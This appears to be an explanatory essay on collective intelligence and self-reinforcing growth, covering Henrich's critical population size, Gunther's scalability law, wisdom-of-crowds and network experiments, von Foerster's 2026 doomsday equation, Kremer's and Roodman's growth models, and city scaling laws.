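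*Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) describes a growing view that technology accumulates gradually between rapid cascades of inventions and drastic losses, and notes that archaeologists often blame the losses on shrinking populations or broken networks. But a sudden fall in N can cause a sudden loss even if there is no critical size. If an epidemic kills the only three people who can build a certain canoe, the skill is lost whatever the value of N*.

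Henrich's critical size is still the strongest candidate for a threshold in human collective intelligence. It has a mechanism and a formula, and laboratory groups have both gained and lost skills roughly as it predicts. The connectivity threshold has firmer mathematics, but people passed it long ago. So far, the evidence shows only that skills increase gradually with population size, and this relationship is weak and inconsistent. Tasmania is the only case that resembles a population falling below the critical size, but the best-documented loss there is a tool that was easy to make.

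An experiment on one skill could test the formula better than another survey of toolkits. Researchers could have several hundred people copy the same expert once, then estimate α from the average loss and β from the spread. If α/β were 2, N* would be about four. Chains with two teachers should lose the skill, chains with four should stay about where they started, and chains with eight should improve it.

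## When more connection makes a group less able

In the paper-plane experiment, the students who saw the most planes made the least progress. Extra connections can hold back other groups too. Keeping in touch takes time away from the work, and people who hear one another's opinions start to make the same mistakes. A group that shares every discovery immediately may also settle on a decent answer before anyone finds a better one.

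### The cost of coordinating

Doubling a group's size roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might have to coordinate. Computer engineers met this problem when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors. Amdahl's law (1967) covers the milder part of it, in which members sometimes have to wait for something they share, such as a manager's signature. N members produce N/(1 + a(N−1)) times as much as one member, where a measures how much waiting the work involves. Each new member still adds something, but the group's output never exceeds 1/a times what one member produces.

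Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, extended the law in 1993. He added a term for the effort of keeping members consistent with one another, which *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) describes as a cost proportional to the square of the group's size:

C(N) = N/(1 + a(N−1) + bN(N−1))

Here C(N) is the group's output as a multiple of one member's, and b measures the cost of consistency. Output peaks at

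N = √((1−a)/b)

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.001, the peak comes near 31 members, who together produce about nine times as much as one.

| Members | Output with queueing alone (b = 0) | Output with coordination costs too (b = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 950 | 19.6 | 1.0 |

In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008), Gunther calls output beyond the peak "retrograde". The curve is fairly flat near the peak. A group of 20 produces 8.6 times as much as one member and a group of 50 produces 8.5 times as much, so a manager who expanded a group from 20 to 50 could easily miss the peak in between. If better tools cut coordination to a tenth of the effort, the peak would move from 31 members to about 97, but output at the peak would rise only from 9.0 to 14.4 times that of one member.

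Some work has hardly any of these delays. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives the example of text search, where each processor can search its own share of the files. A group can also avoid the peak by limiting who has to coordinate with whom. If each member deals with only ten others, the last term in the formula becomes 10bN. Output then climbs towards 1/(a + 10b), nearly 17 times one member's, and never falls. Large organisations do something like this with departments, and *Collective intelligence in teams* observes that big groups tend to split into subgroups anyway.

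Teams of people may perform best at sizes well above those psychologists usually study. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Watts, Mao and Suri had 47 teams of one to 32 people map reports of a disaster. People in teams made less effort than people working alone, but they collaborated more as the teams grew. The largest teams did better than the same number of people working independently, so on this task the benefits of coordination still outweighed its drawbacks at 32 members.

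More talk doesn't necessarily mean better coordination. *AI-Augmented Co-Design in Healthcare* (December 2025) followed six teams working with AI tools. The number of times members spoke had almost no correlation with experts' ratings of the results (−0.01), and teams with more frequent, shorter turns thought they had worked together less well. Six teams are far too few to settle the matter.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

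Coordination is less of a burden when a group only has to vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large juries in 1785. Suppose jurors choose between two answers by majority vote, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. A jury of 11 is then right about 75% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. If each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

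Condorcet's theorem therefore has a threshold in how good the members are, at p = ½. Adding people makes a group more accurate if its members are right more than half the time, and less accurate if they are right less than half the time. King and Cowlishaw (2007), in *When to use social information*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of animals deciding where to feed or how to avoid predators. Animals should avoid pooling their information if it is right less than half the time. If it is right at least half the time, they should rely on the group more, especially when the group is large.

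The theorem also assumes that members make their mistakes independently, and people who read the same newspapers don't. Suppose each person estimates a quantity, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n estimates is then (1 + (n−1)r)/n times the variance of one estimate. Independent judges could do equally well with only

n/(1 + (n−1)r)

members. This is Amdahl's formula with r in place of a, so a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/r independent judges. If r is 0.1, ten people are worth about five independent judges, a hundred are worth nine, and the whole population of the world is worth ten.

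A fixed correlation only slows the gains from adding people, but connecting them can reverse those gains if it raises the correlation, r. A hundred people with r at 0.02 are equivalent to about 34 independent judges. If they start following one another's opinions and r rises to 0.2, they are equivalent to only about five. Copies of one AI model may make many of the same errors even before they exchange messages.

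In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) tested whether learning others' opinions makes a crowd less accurate. They asked 144 people to estimate quantities and then revise their answers over several rounds. Some people saw no one else's answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. According to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), when people saw the average or every answer, their own answers grew more alike and the group as a whole moved further from the truth. Lorenz and colleagues also found that people grew more confident as their answers converged, although the answers had not improved.

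Other researchers disagreed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) called the result surprising, because earlier work had found that people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from their group. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions. The median error of individuals fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw others' answers, and to 9.8 after another round. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) also found that accuracy improved, by a similar amount whether people saw all the answers or only an average.

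Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose three people guess that a jar of 100 sweets holds 60, 90 and 150. Their average is exactly right. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 80, 95 and 125. Each person's error has halved, but the average is still 100, so the group's estimate is no more accurate. If instead the two people with lower guesses move halfway towards 150, the average rises to 125.

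Whether following that person is a mistake depends on the right answer. If the jar had held 130 sweets, moving towards the highest guess would have helped. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends on how much it is concentrated in a few people and how the group's first guesses are spread. The riskiest case is a crowd that starts with a shared bias. As *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out, discussion can then make people agree more closely on the wrong answer, and an outsider might mistake that agreement for knowledge.

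### Why a small group can judge best

In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014), Kao and Couzin modelled animals that use several sources of information. Some give every animal the same cue, such as a smell drifting across a whole field, while others give each animal its own impression.

Suppose, similarly, that a group of hikers has to choose between two paths. A signpost that everyone can see is right 60% of the time, and each hiker's own impression of the terrain is right 70% of the time. Each hiker has a 40% chance of following the signpost and otherwise trusts their own impression. The group then takes a majority vote.

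| Hikers | Chance that the majority chooses correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 101 | 62% |
| Very many | 60% |

When the signpost is wrong, only 42% of hikers choose correctly on average. A small group can still have a correct majority by chance, but a large one almost never does. A large group is therefore only about as accurate as the signpost, which is less accurate than a single hiker. This example has a sharp threshold at about 29%. If the hikers followed the signpost less often than that, enough of them would rely on their own impressions that a large enough group would almost always choose correctly, even when the signpost was wrong.

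Couzin's institute, the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, reports in *Collective Decision-Making* that very large groups did best in only a minority of the model's environments. In most, the best size was limited and often small. Condorcet's result can therefore easily fail once members share a cue. The proportion of environments that favoured very large groups depends on which ones the modellers included, so it can't be used to estimate how often real groups are too large.

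Not every animal in a large group necessarily helps make its decisions. In Princeton University's *Too many chefs* (2014), Couzin says that the number of decision-makers is what matters, and the article notes that a few fish often decide for a whole school. A follow-up, *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, found that splitting a group into modules reduces the number of opinions that effectively count. This wastes information when members judge independently, but it can improve decisions when a shared cue would otherwise dominate.

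### Settling on an answer too early

When a group searches for the answer to a problem, its members can copy a good answer so quickly that they stop looking for a better one. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this in 2007. Each agent held a string of 20 ones and zeros, representing one of about a million possible solutions. How much each digit added to a solution's quality depended on several other digits, so improving a solution could require changing many digits at once, because every smaller change made it worse. Researchers call such a problem "rugged" because its solutions resemble a landscape with many peaks, where a climber who only walks uphill can get stuck on a low one.

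In each round, agents copied a neighbour's solution if it was better than theirs, and otherwise tried changing a digit of their own. Fully connected groups improved faster at first, but groups with fewer links did better in the long run because different neighbourhoods kept exploring different peaks.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite with people. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a map for its most rewarding point, using eight networks. The networks that spread information fastest did best, even though the researchers had chosen a rugged landscape that should have favoured slower networks.

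Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, gave 24 groups of six students a different kind of task. The students mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. Of the 56 mixtures they could make at the start, two produced a new ingredient, and each new ingredient opened a separate line of better remedies. After three steps along each line, the students could improve the remedies further only by combining the two lines.

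In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 rounds. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. Partners saw only each other's work for the first 36 rounds, after which members took turns visiting other pairs for three rounds at a time. None of the fully connected groups completed both lines, but seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Their members usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two rounds of its discovery, so the whole group advanced along one line and found its best remedy after only 35 rounds on average.

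Seven out of twelve against none is a large difference, even for such a small experiment. However, Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required both lines, and three of the five partly connected groups that failed did so because all their pairs happened to choose the same one. The students also could not forget how to make an ingredient. Derex and Boyd point out that small isolated groups outside the laboratory do lose skills, the problem Henrich described, so the best level of connection probably lies in between. In their later model with Charles Perreault, *Divide and conquer* (2018), a middle level did work best.

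The BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, live in separate camps that occasionally exchange people and knowledge, and they may benefit from this pattern. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that they use 32 medicinal plants and that no individual in the study knew all of them.

### Breaks in contact

A group can also vary its contact over time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Everyone had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each. Some could see the other two people's latest routes in every round, some only in every third round, and some never.

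| Contact | Trials in which a group found the shortest route | Different routes found per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

People with intermittent contact found routes that were as good on average as those of people with constant contact, and they found the best route about as often as people who worked alone (48.3% versus 44.1%, a gap that could easily be chance). Even the person with the best route improved more after seeing the others' routes, because a worse route can contain a good stretch that the best one lacks.

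The advantage nearly disappeared when people could reload their own best route with a click. People in the three conditions then found the shortest route in 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1% of trials. Going back to a saved route reduced exploration much as copying a neighbour did, so performance seems to depend on how many different solutions people keep considering.

### What separates the tasks

Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016), in *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, simulated groups of 100 agents on 15 different problems. By changing only the problem, they reproduced both Lazer and Friedman's result and one consistent with Mason and Watts's. On some problems, groups with local networks did better in the end. On others, including Mason and Watts's map, fully connected groups led early, but groups with local networks later caught up. On a few easy problems, the network made little difference.

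Mason and Watts's map has about 1,090 peaks and one of the Lazer and Friedman problems has about 1,140, yet different networks do better on them, so the number of peaks doesn't explain the difference. Derex and Boyd explain it better by noting that a player on the map can jump from any point to any other. A group stuck on a low peak needs only one lucky guess to escape. In the remedy game, a group that has climbed one line can't reach the combined remedies until somebody goes back and works through the other line, and every step of that looks like a loss. Quick copying therefore does little harm when anyone can reach later solutions, but a lot when those solutions depend on a history of earlier discoveries, as they do in much, though not all, technology.

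A group's performance also depends on how its members search and copy. Barkoczi and colleagues found that agents did much better when a fifth of their own searches were random jumps instead of small changes. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both conflicting results by changing only how agents copied. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, explains that dense networks are better when members adopt the most common solution, and sparser ones are better when members copy whoever is doing best.

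This fits *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), which reports 16 competitions among data scientists building statistical models. The participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, and the groups with slower networks found better solutions every time. But dense links can help a group gather information. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found that, in networks of 16 people, tight clusters gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories to explain it.

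*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models copying and collaboration separately. In the model, groups that used their links only to copy better members often did worse than the same people working alone. When members mainly combined their different perspectives to find new solutions, dense networks did best. The best plan was to collaborate first and copy later. After one round of collaboration in a ten-round problem, a fully connected group did better than one arranged in a line, both on average and in its best solution. The model leaves out the coordination overhead that Gunther's law would add to collaboration, but it suggests that the timing of copying can matter more than the number of links.

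### Extending a steep curve

The same number of links can bring a group both a sudden gain in skill and a loss of variety. In the simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019), skill jumped once the average member had about five links, because more people were learning and improving the same few things. The group then had fewer different skills, so it became more able only if its problems required great skill at a few things rather than some skill at many.

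Steep early gains are also a poor guide to what happens later. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) notes that Gunther's law can describe superlinear output if a is negative, meaning that members make one another more productive. If a is −0.05 and b is still 0.001, ten members produce about 16 times as much as one, and twenty produce about 47 times as much. Someone who measured only those two groups would conclude that doubling the membership triples the output, and would expect a hundred members to produce nearly 600 times as much as one. Under the formula, they produce only about 17 times as much, because output peaks at about 32 members.

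Nor does spending the output on new members turn this into a runaway. In a very large group, C(N) is close to 1/(bN), so if the group grows at a rate proportional to its output, the growth exponent p approaches −1. If each member coordinates with only a fixed number of others, output levels off and p approaches 0. (In models of research, the parallelisation exponent covers losses of this kind.)

A group can escape these limits by lowering a and b as it grows, as organisations did with the telephone and the filing cabinet. But to grow tenfold while keeping output per member constant, it would have to cut a (queueing) to about a tenth of its original value and b (coordination) to about a hundredth.

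## Growth that feeds on itself: populations, cities and a date that has passed

For most of history, the human population's percentage growth rate rose as the population grew, which can't happen in a group obeying Gunther's formula. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) attributed this pattern to communication and calculated that, if it continued, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

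### One player against nature

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and an early figure in cybernetics. He and his colleagues began with animals. If each animal has a fixed chance of breeding and a fixed chance of dying, the population grows exponentially. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population follows an S-shaped curve.

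Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might do the opposite. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is a stronger player, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, attributes the difference from bacteria to people's ability to think, but the 1960 argument also depends on people sharing their ideas.

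The paper assumes that the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and k is a constant. (This k has nothing to do with the reproduction number.) The growth equation is then

dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

so the growth exponent p is 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where t is the present date, t0 is the date of the singularity and K is another constant.

The economist David Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that exponential growth requires no contact between people. Two separate populations that each grow at 1% a year still grow at 1% when counted together. If p is 2, however, the growth rate does depend on contact, because splitting a population into two isolated halves also halves the growth rate of each.

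### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

To find the constants, von Foerster's team collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copied from others. The best fit gave t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. With k at 0.990, the growth exponent is 2.01.

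Because k is so close to 1, the formula says, near enough, that the population is 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Halving the years left doubles the population, so each doubling should use up about half the remaining time. The paper's own equation for the doubling time confirms this:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t0 − t) = 0.503 × (t0 − t)

The paper's figure of 0.445 here must be a slip. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next three doublings should have taken about 34, 17 and 8 years.

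The exact day was partly a private joke, since the .87 in 2026.87 falls in mid-November and von Foerster's birthday was on the 13th. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who stresses the margin of five and a half years either way. By the paper's own estimate, the singularity could have come any time from 2021 to 2032, so an uneventful November 13 proves little, and the size of the population is much better evidence.

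The formula also fails when run backwards. It gives a plausible-sounding 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues enjoyed this result and blamed it on their assumption that people communicate, which loses its meaning in the distant past.

### When the formula failed

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth over the next decade (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
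|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | | |

For 30 years there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says it worked until the 1990s. The 2025 paper *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* instead dates the divergence to the late 1970s.

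Both dates are defensible because one describes the growth rate and the other describes the total population. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s and had fallen clearly below the formula's by the 1980s, but the actual population was already larger than the formula's, which didn't catch up until the mid-1990s. Someone who watched only the totals would have thought the formula still held for about 25 years after growth had stopped accelerating. The growth rate is therefore a better guide than the total to whether runaway growth has started or ended.

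The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Cohen objects that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, whose last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to hold its population steady. According to the paper, this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, and families to just over two children. It suggested that laws and taxes might be necessary, but most of the fall in the birth rate came from couples' own decisions.

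Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that von Foerster's team did not believe in the singularity. Rocha, who discussed the original paper with von Foerster, describes it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules can't predict a system that adapts, and as a call to limit population growth before nature did. The original paper's deadpan tone makes this hard to see. It states "with considerable confidence" that technology will feed everyone for at least three more generations, then adds that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". But it also proposes a way to control population, which suggests that the team didn't consider the singularity inevitable. They probably took the acceleration seriously and used the infinity to get attention.

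### Ideas that everyone can use

The metaphor of a coalition against nature does not explain how an extra person in China speeds up growth in France. Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* by combining two older ideas in economics.

In Thomas Malthus's account, each extra worker on a fixed amount of land adds less food than the last, so a population grows until income per person falls to the level at which births and deaths balance. If output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population and α is less than 1, then income per person is A·N^(α−1). Holding income per person constant makes N proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If 1 − α is a third, which Kremer considers a generous figure for land's share of output, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

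The other idea is that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone eventually gets the use of it, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The growth rate of A is then g·N, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of N = g·N/(1 − α)

This is the growth equation with p = 2, the same exponent as von Foerster's. More people have more ideas, they use those ideas to produce more food, and the food supports more people.

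Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. On average, each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth. (Von Foerster's formula implies about 0.53 for 1960.) When Kremer estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on how much weight he gave the early periods and whether he included the years after 1970. All these values are above 1, but the range is too wide to establish the exact exponent.

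Growth can run away even if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, each one yields a smaller percentage gain as knowledge accumulates. With land's share at a third, p then falls from 2 to about 1.67. Growth still runs away, because better technology brings in so many new inventors. Exhausted fields of research therefore don't rule out a runaway by themselves, because they lower p, but whether it stays above 1 depends on how strongly the rest of the loop responds.

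In Kremer's fuller model, more food eventually stops leading to more people. Pregnancy and childhood take time, which limits how fast a population can grow. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Kremer notes that without this change the simple equation would give an infinite population in finite time. New ideas kept raising incomes but no longer increased the population, so the feedback loop ended without famine or a shortage of land.

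### Five landmasses

There is only one world population, so Kremer looked for separate populations to compare. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the ice age cut most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, which lies between Australia and Tasmania. If population density had been about equal everywhere until then, the larger landmasses started with more inventors and should have advanced faster.

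| Landmass | Area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's model (people per km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did Tasmanians, who had the much smaller toolkit that Henrich tried to explain. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited landmasses would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order.

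The order is striking, but it can't show that population was the cause, because larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates. The ranking by density is less certain than the ranking by technology, because Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert.

The model fits the numbers much less well than the order. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to make the feedback more than six times as strong as the estimate from world population. At that strength, the Old World's population would have been growing at about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in the 1570s. The model also gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population. Kremer suggests several explanations, including an underestimate of the starting population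 and very limited contact across the Sahara. Flinders Island is a different problem, because technology never declines in the simple model. To explain the island, Kremer would have to add a loss of knowledge, which gives small populations a critical size like Henrich's N*.

### From people to output

Since the 1960s, population has been a poor measure of how much humanity can do. Roodman applied the same equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using estimates that go back to 10,000 BC. His version adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The best estimate of p was 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model started from 2019, the median year in which gross world product became infinite was 2047.

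In the model, the chance that output would never explode was about one in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right, so it isn't evidence for the equation. Recent growth gives some reason to doubt it. By the formula given earlier for the date of a singularity, the time left is 1/((p − 1) × the current growth rate). With p at 1.55 and 28 years to go, and ignoring the shocks, the world economy should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Its actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7% a year, enough to double it. Starting from that rate, the formula gives a singularity near 2069.

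Roodman thinks the result may point to a great increase in output still to come, most plausibly caused by AI, or to a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. He also argues that standard models produce steady growth only when economists assume it from the start, so the past two centuries of steady growth in rich countries need more explanation than the long acceleration before them. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account of the work, commented that a model of early growth naturally stops fitting at some point, as Kremer's did, and that this should surprise nobody.

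In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the figures for ancient populations and economies are largely guesswork. He thought we can't use them to tell whether growth accelerated steadily over ten thousand years or rose in a few separate jumps, of which the Industrial Revolution was by far the best documented.

The way scholars built these datasets supports him. Kremer took most of his figures from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison also relied heavily on that atlas for the centuries before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023). *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong, 1998) takes its population figures from Kremer and, in one version, estimates early incomes by assuming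 a constant relationship between income and population growth. When several of these datasets show the same curve, it is partly because they share sources, and a curve fitted to DeLong's early figures partly reproduces his assumption.

Kremer partly answered this by arguing that random errors should hide the pattern. An undercount in one century makes that century's population look small and its growth look fast, whereas his model predicts that larger populations grow faster. His argument doesn't cover errors that come from scholars' shared beliefs about the past. Even so, no plausible error could remove the overall acceleration. Kremer's figures put growth at 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and at about 2% in the 1960s. It is doubtful whether one equation describes the whole acceleration.

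### One law or several

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives a reason to think that hyperbolic growth did not continue. In hyperbolic growth, a population N is proportional to 1 divided by the years left before a fixed date, so a graph of 1/N falls in a straight line towards zero. Any change in the growth pattern shows up as a bend in that line.

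Yakovenko finds several. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took nearly 3,000 years to multiply by 2.7. It then accelerated slowly until about 1700. Between 1700 and 2000 it accelerated much faster, along a line that reaches zero in 2030, and since 2000 the points have curved away from that line. For the periods before and after 1700 he uses the same equation with different constants:

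dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term is ordinary exponential growth, and the second is von Foerster's with p = 2. Around 1693, C fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, which made the feedback four times as strong. Without this change, the singularity would come 1,100 years later, in 3130, and there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

So p was already 2 in the term that mattered, and the constant in front of it changed. Yakovenko attributes the change to coal and other fossil fuels. The timing fits, but world population and carbon dioxide rose together for three centuries, and that alone can't show which drove the other. The finding falls between Roodman's view and Garfinkel's, because there was a sharp break but growth fed on itself both before and after it. Robin Hanson had earlier moved further from the single curve than Garfinkel did. As Roodman describes it, Hanson's model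 adds together several exponential growth modes, each of which takes over from a slower one.

*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) describes the end of the loop by letting the growth rate depend on e^(KN), where N is the population and K is a constant unrelated to von Foerster's. A larger population grows faster when K is positive and more slowly when it is negative. In the best fit, K switches from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. This dates the switch but doesn't explain it, because a simple equation can describe almost any history if its constants are allowed to change.

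Forecasts from such fits deserve little trust. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette predicted a singularity in both population and output in 2052, give or take ten years, and noted that growth had been slowing since 1970. Yakovenko expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations estimates that the population is already about 8.3 billion, though its counts are slightly higher than his, and expects a peak in the 2080s.

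### Cities

Cities get round the difficulty that there is only one world. Hundreds of them exist at the same time under the same laws, so researchers can compare large ones with small ones. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues did this in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). For each quantity Y they fitted

Y = Y0·N^β

where N is a city's population and Y0 is a constant. If β is above 1, the quantity is superlinear.

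| Quantity | β | Doubling the city multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in private research (United States) | 1.34 | 2.53 |
| New patents (United States) | 1.27 | 2.41 |
| New AIDS cases (United States) | 1.23 | 2.35 |
| Serious crimes (United States) | 1.16 | 2.23 |
| Total wages (United States) | 1.12 | 2.17 |
| Household water use (China) | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | 1.78 |
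| Petrol stations (United States) | 0.77 | 1.71 |

As a city grows, things that people share, such as roads, increase more slowly than its population, while things that depend on people meeting, both good and bad, increase faster. By these figures, a city ten times larger than another has about 1.9 times as many patents and 1.4 times as many serious crimes per person. These rates rise smoothly with population, and no city size stands out as a threshold.

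A threshold does appear in the equation that Bettencourt's team wrote for how a city grows. It supposes that a city spends its output first on maintaining its residents, at a cost of R each, and then on adding new ones, at a cost of E each:

dN/dt = (Y0·N^β − R·N)/E

If β is below 1, the city levels off. If β is above 1, everything depends on whether the city starts above the size

N = (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1))

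A city below the critical size can't cover its maintenance and shrinks. A larger one has a surplus that grows faster than the city does, so in the equation its growth exponent approaches β and its size reaches infinity in finite time. With β at 1.15, a 10% rise in the cost of maintaining each resident nearly doubles the critical size. Yakovenko points out that the same equation doesn't fit the history of world population, which never showed such a threshold.

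Bettencourt's team argued that as a city approaches its singularity, its need for resources outruns any supply, and growth would stop or reverse without a major innovation. An innovation such as piped water or the railway starts a new growth curve with new constants and a later singularity. But the city is larger when the new curve starts, so it has less time before the next singularity. If we ignore maintenance, the time left is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so with β at 1.15 a city ten times larger has about 29% less time. To keep growing without a crisis, cities therefore need major innovations at ever shorter intervals.

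This treadmill is the best-known part of the work and also the weakest. The exponents describe output, but the equation also assumes that a city turns its surplus into residents. Cities mostly grow because people move there or because national populations rise, and economists have generally found that a city's percentage growth depends little on its size. That means the growth exponent is about 1, which produces no singularity, even if β for patents is 1.27.

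The exponents are also disputed. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that total output is bound to rise with population, so almost any law looks accurate on a graph of totals. Output per person varies a great deal between cities of the same size, and other curves fit it about as well as a power law. He also found that the mix of industries could account for much of the apparent effect of size. Finance and software firms gather in large cities, and a small city that gained a million people wouldn't necessarily attract them.

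Estimates of β can also depend on how researchers define a city's boundaries. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, redrew the cities of England and Wales thousands of ways, using different cut-offs for population density and commuting. Many of the exponents changed with the definition, and for most of them growth in proportion to population described the data at least as well. Jorge Leitão and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, found that the answer often depended on what the statistician assumed about random variation between cities. For some quantities, the data couldn't rule out a β of exactly 1.

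Larger cities probably make people somewhat more productive, since studies using many methods find higher wages there in many countries. But an exponent of 1.1 rather than 1.0 means only 7% more output per person for each doubling of population, and ambitious people moving to big cities could produce a gap of that size even if connections between people had no effect.

### Combining everything with everything

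*Dynamics of a Birth–Death Process Based on Combinatorial Innovation* (Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Stuart Kauffman, 2020) models ideas themselves rather than populations or cities. In the model, people make new things by combining old ones, such as a boat and a steam engine, and things also disappear at random. The number of things stays low for a long time, then shoots up to infinity at a finite date.

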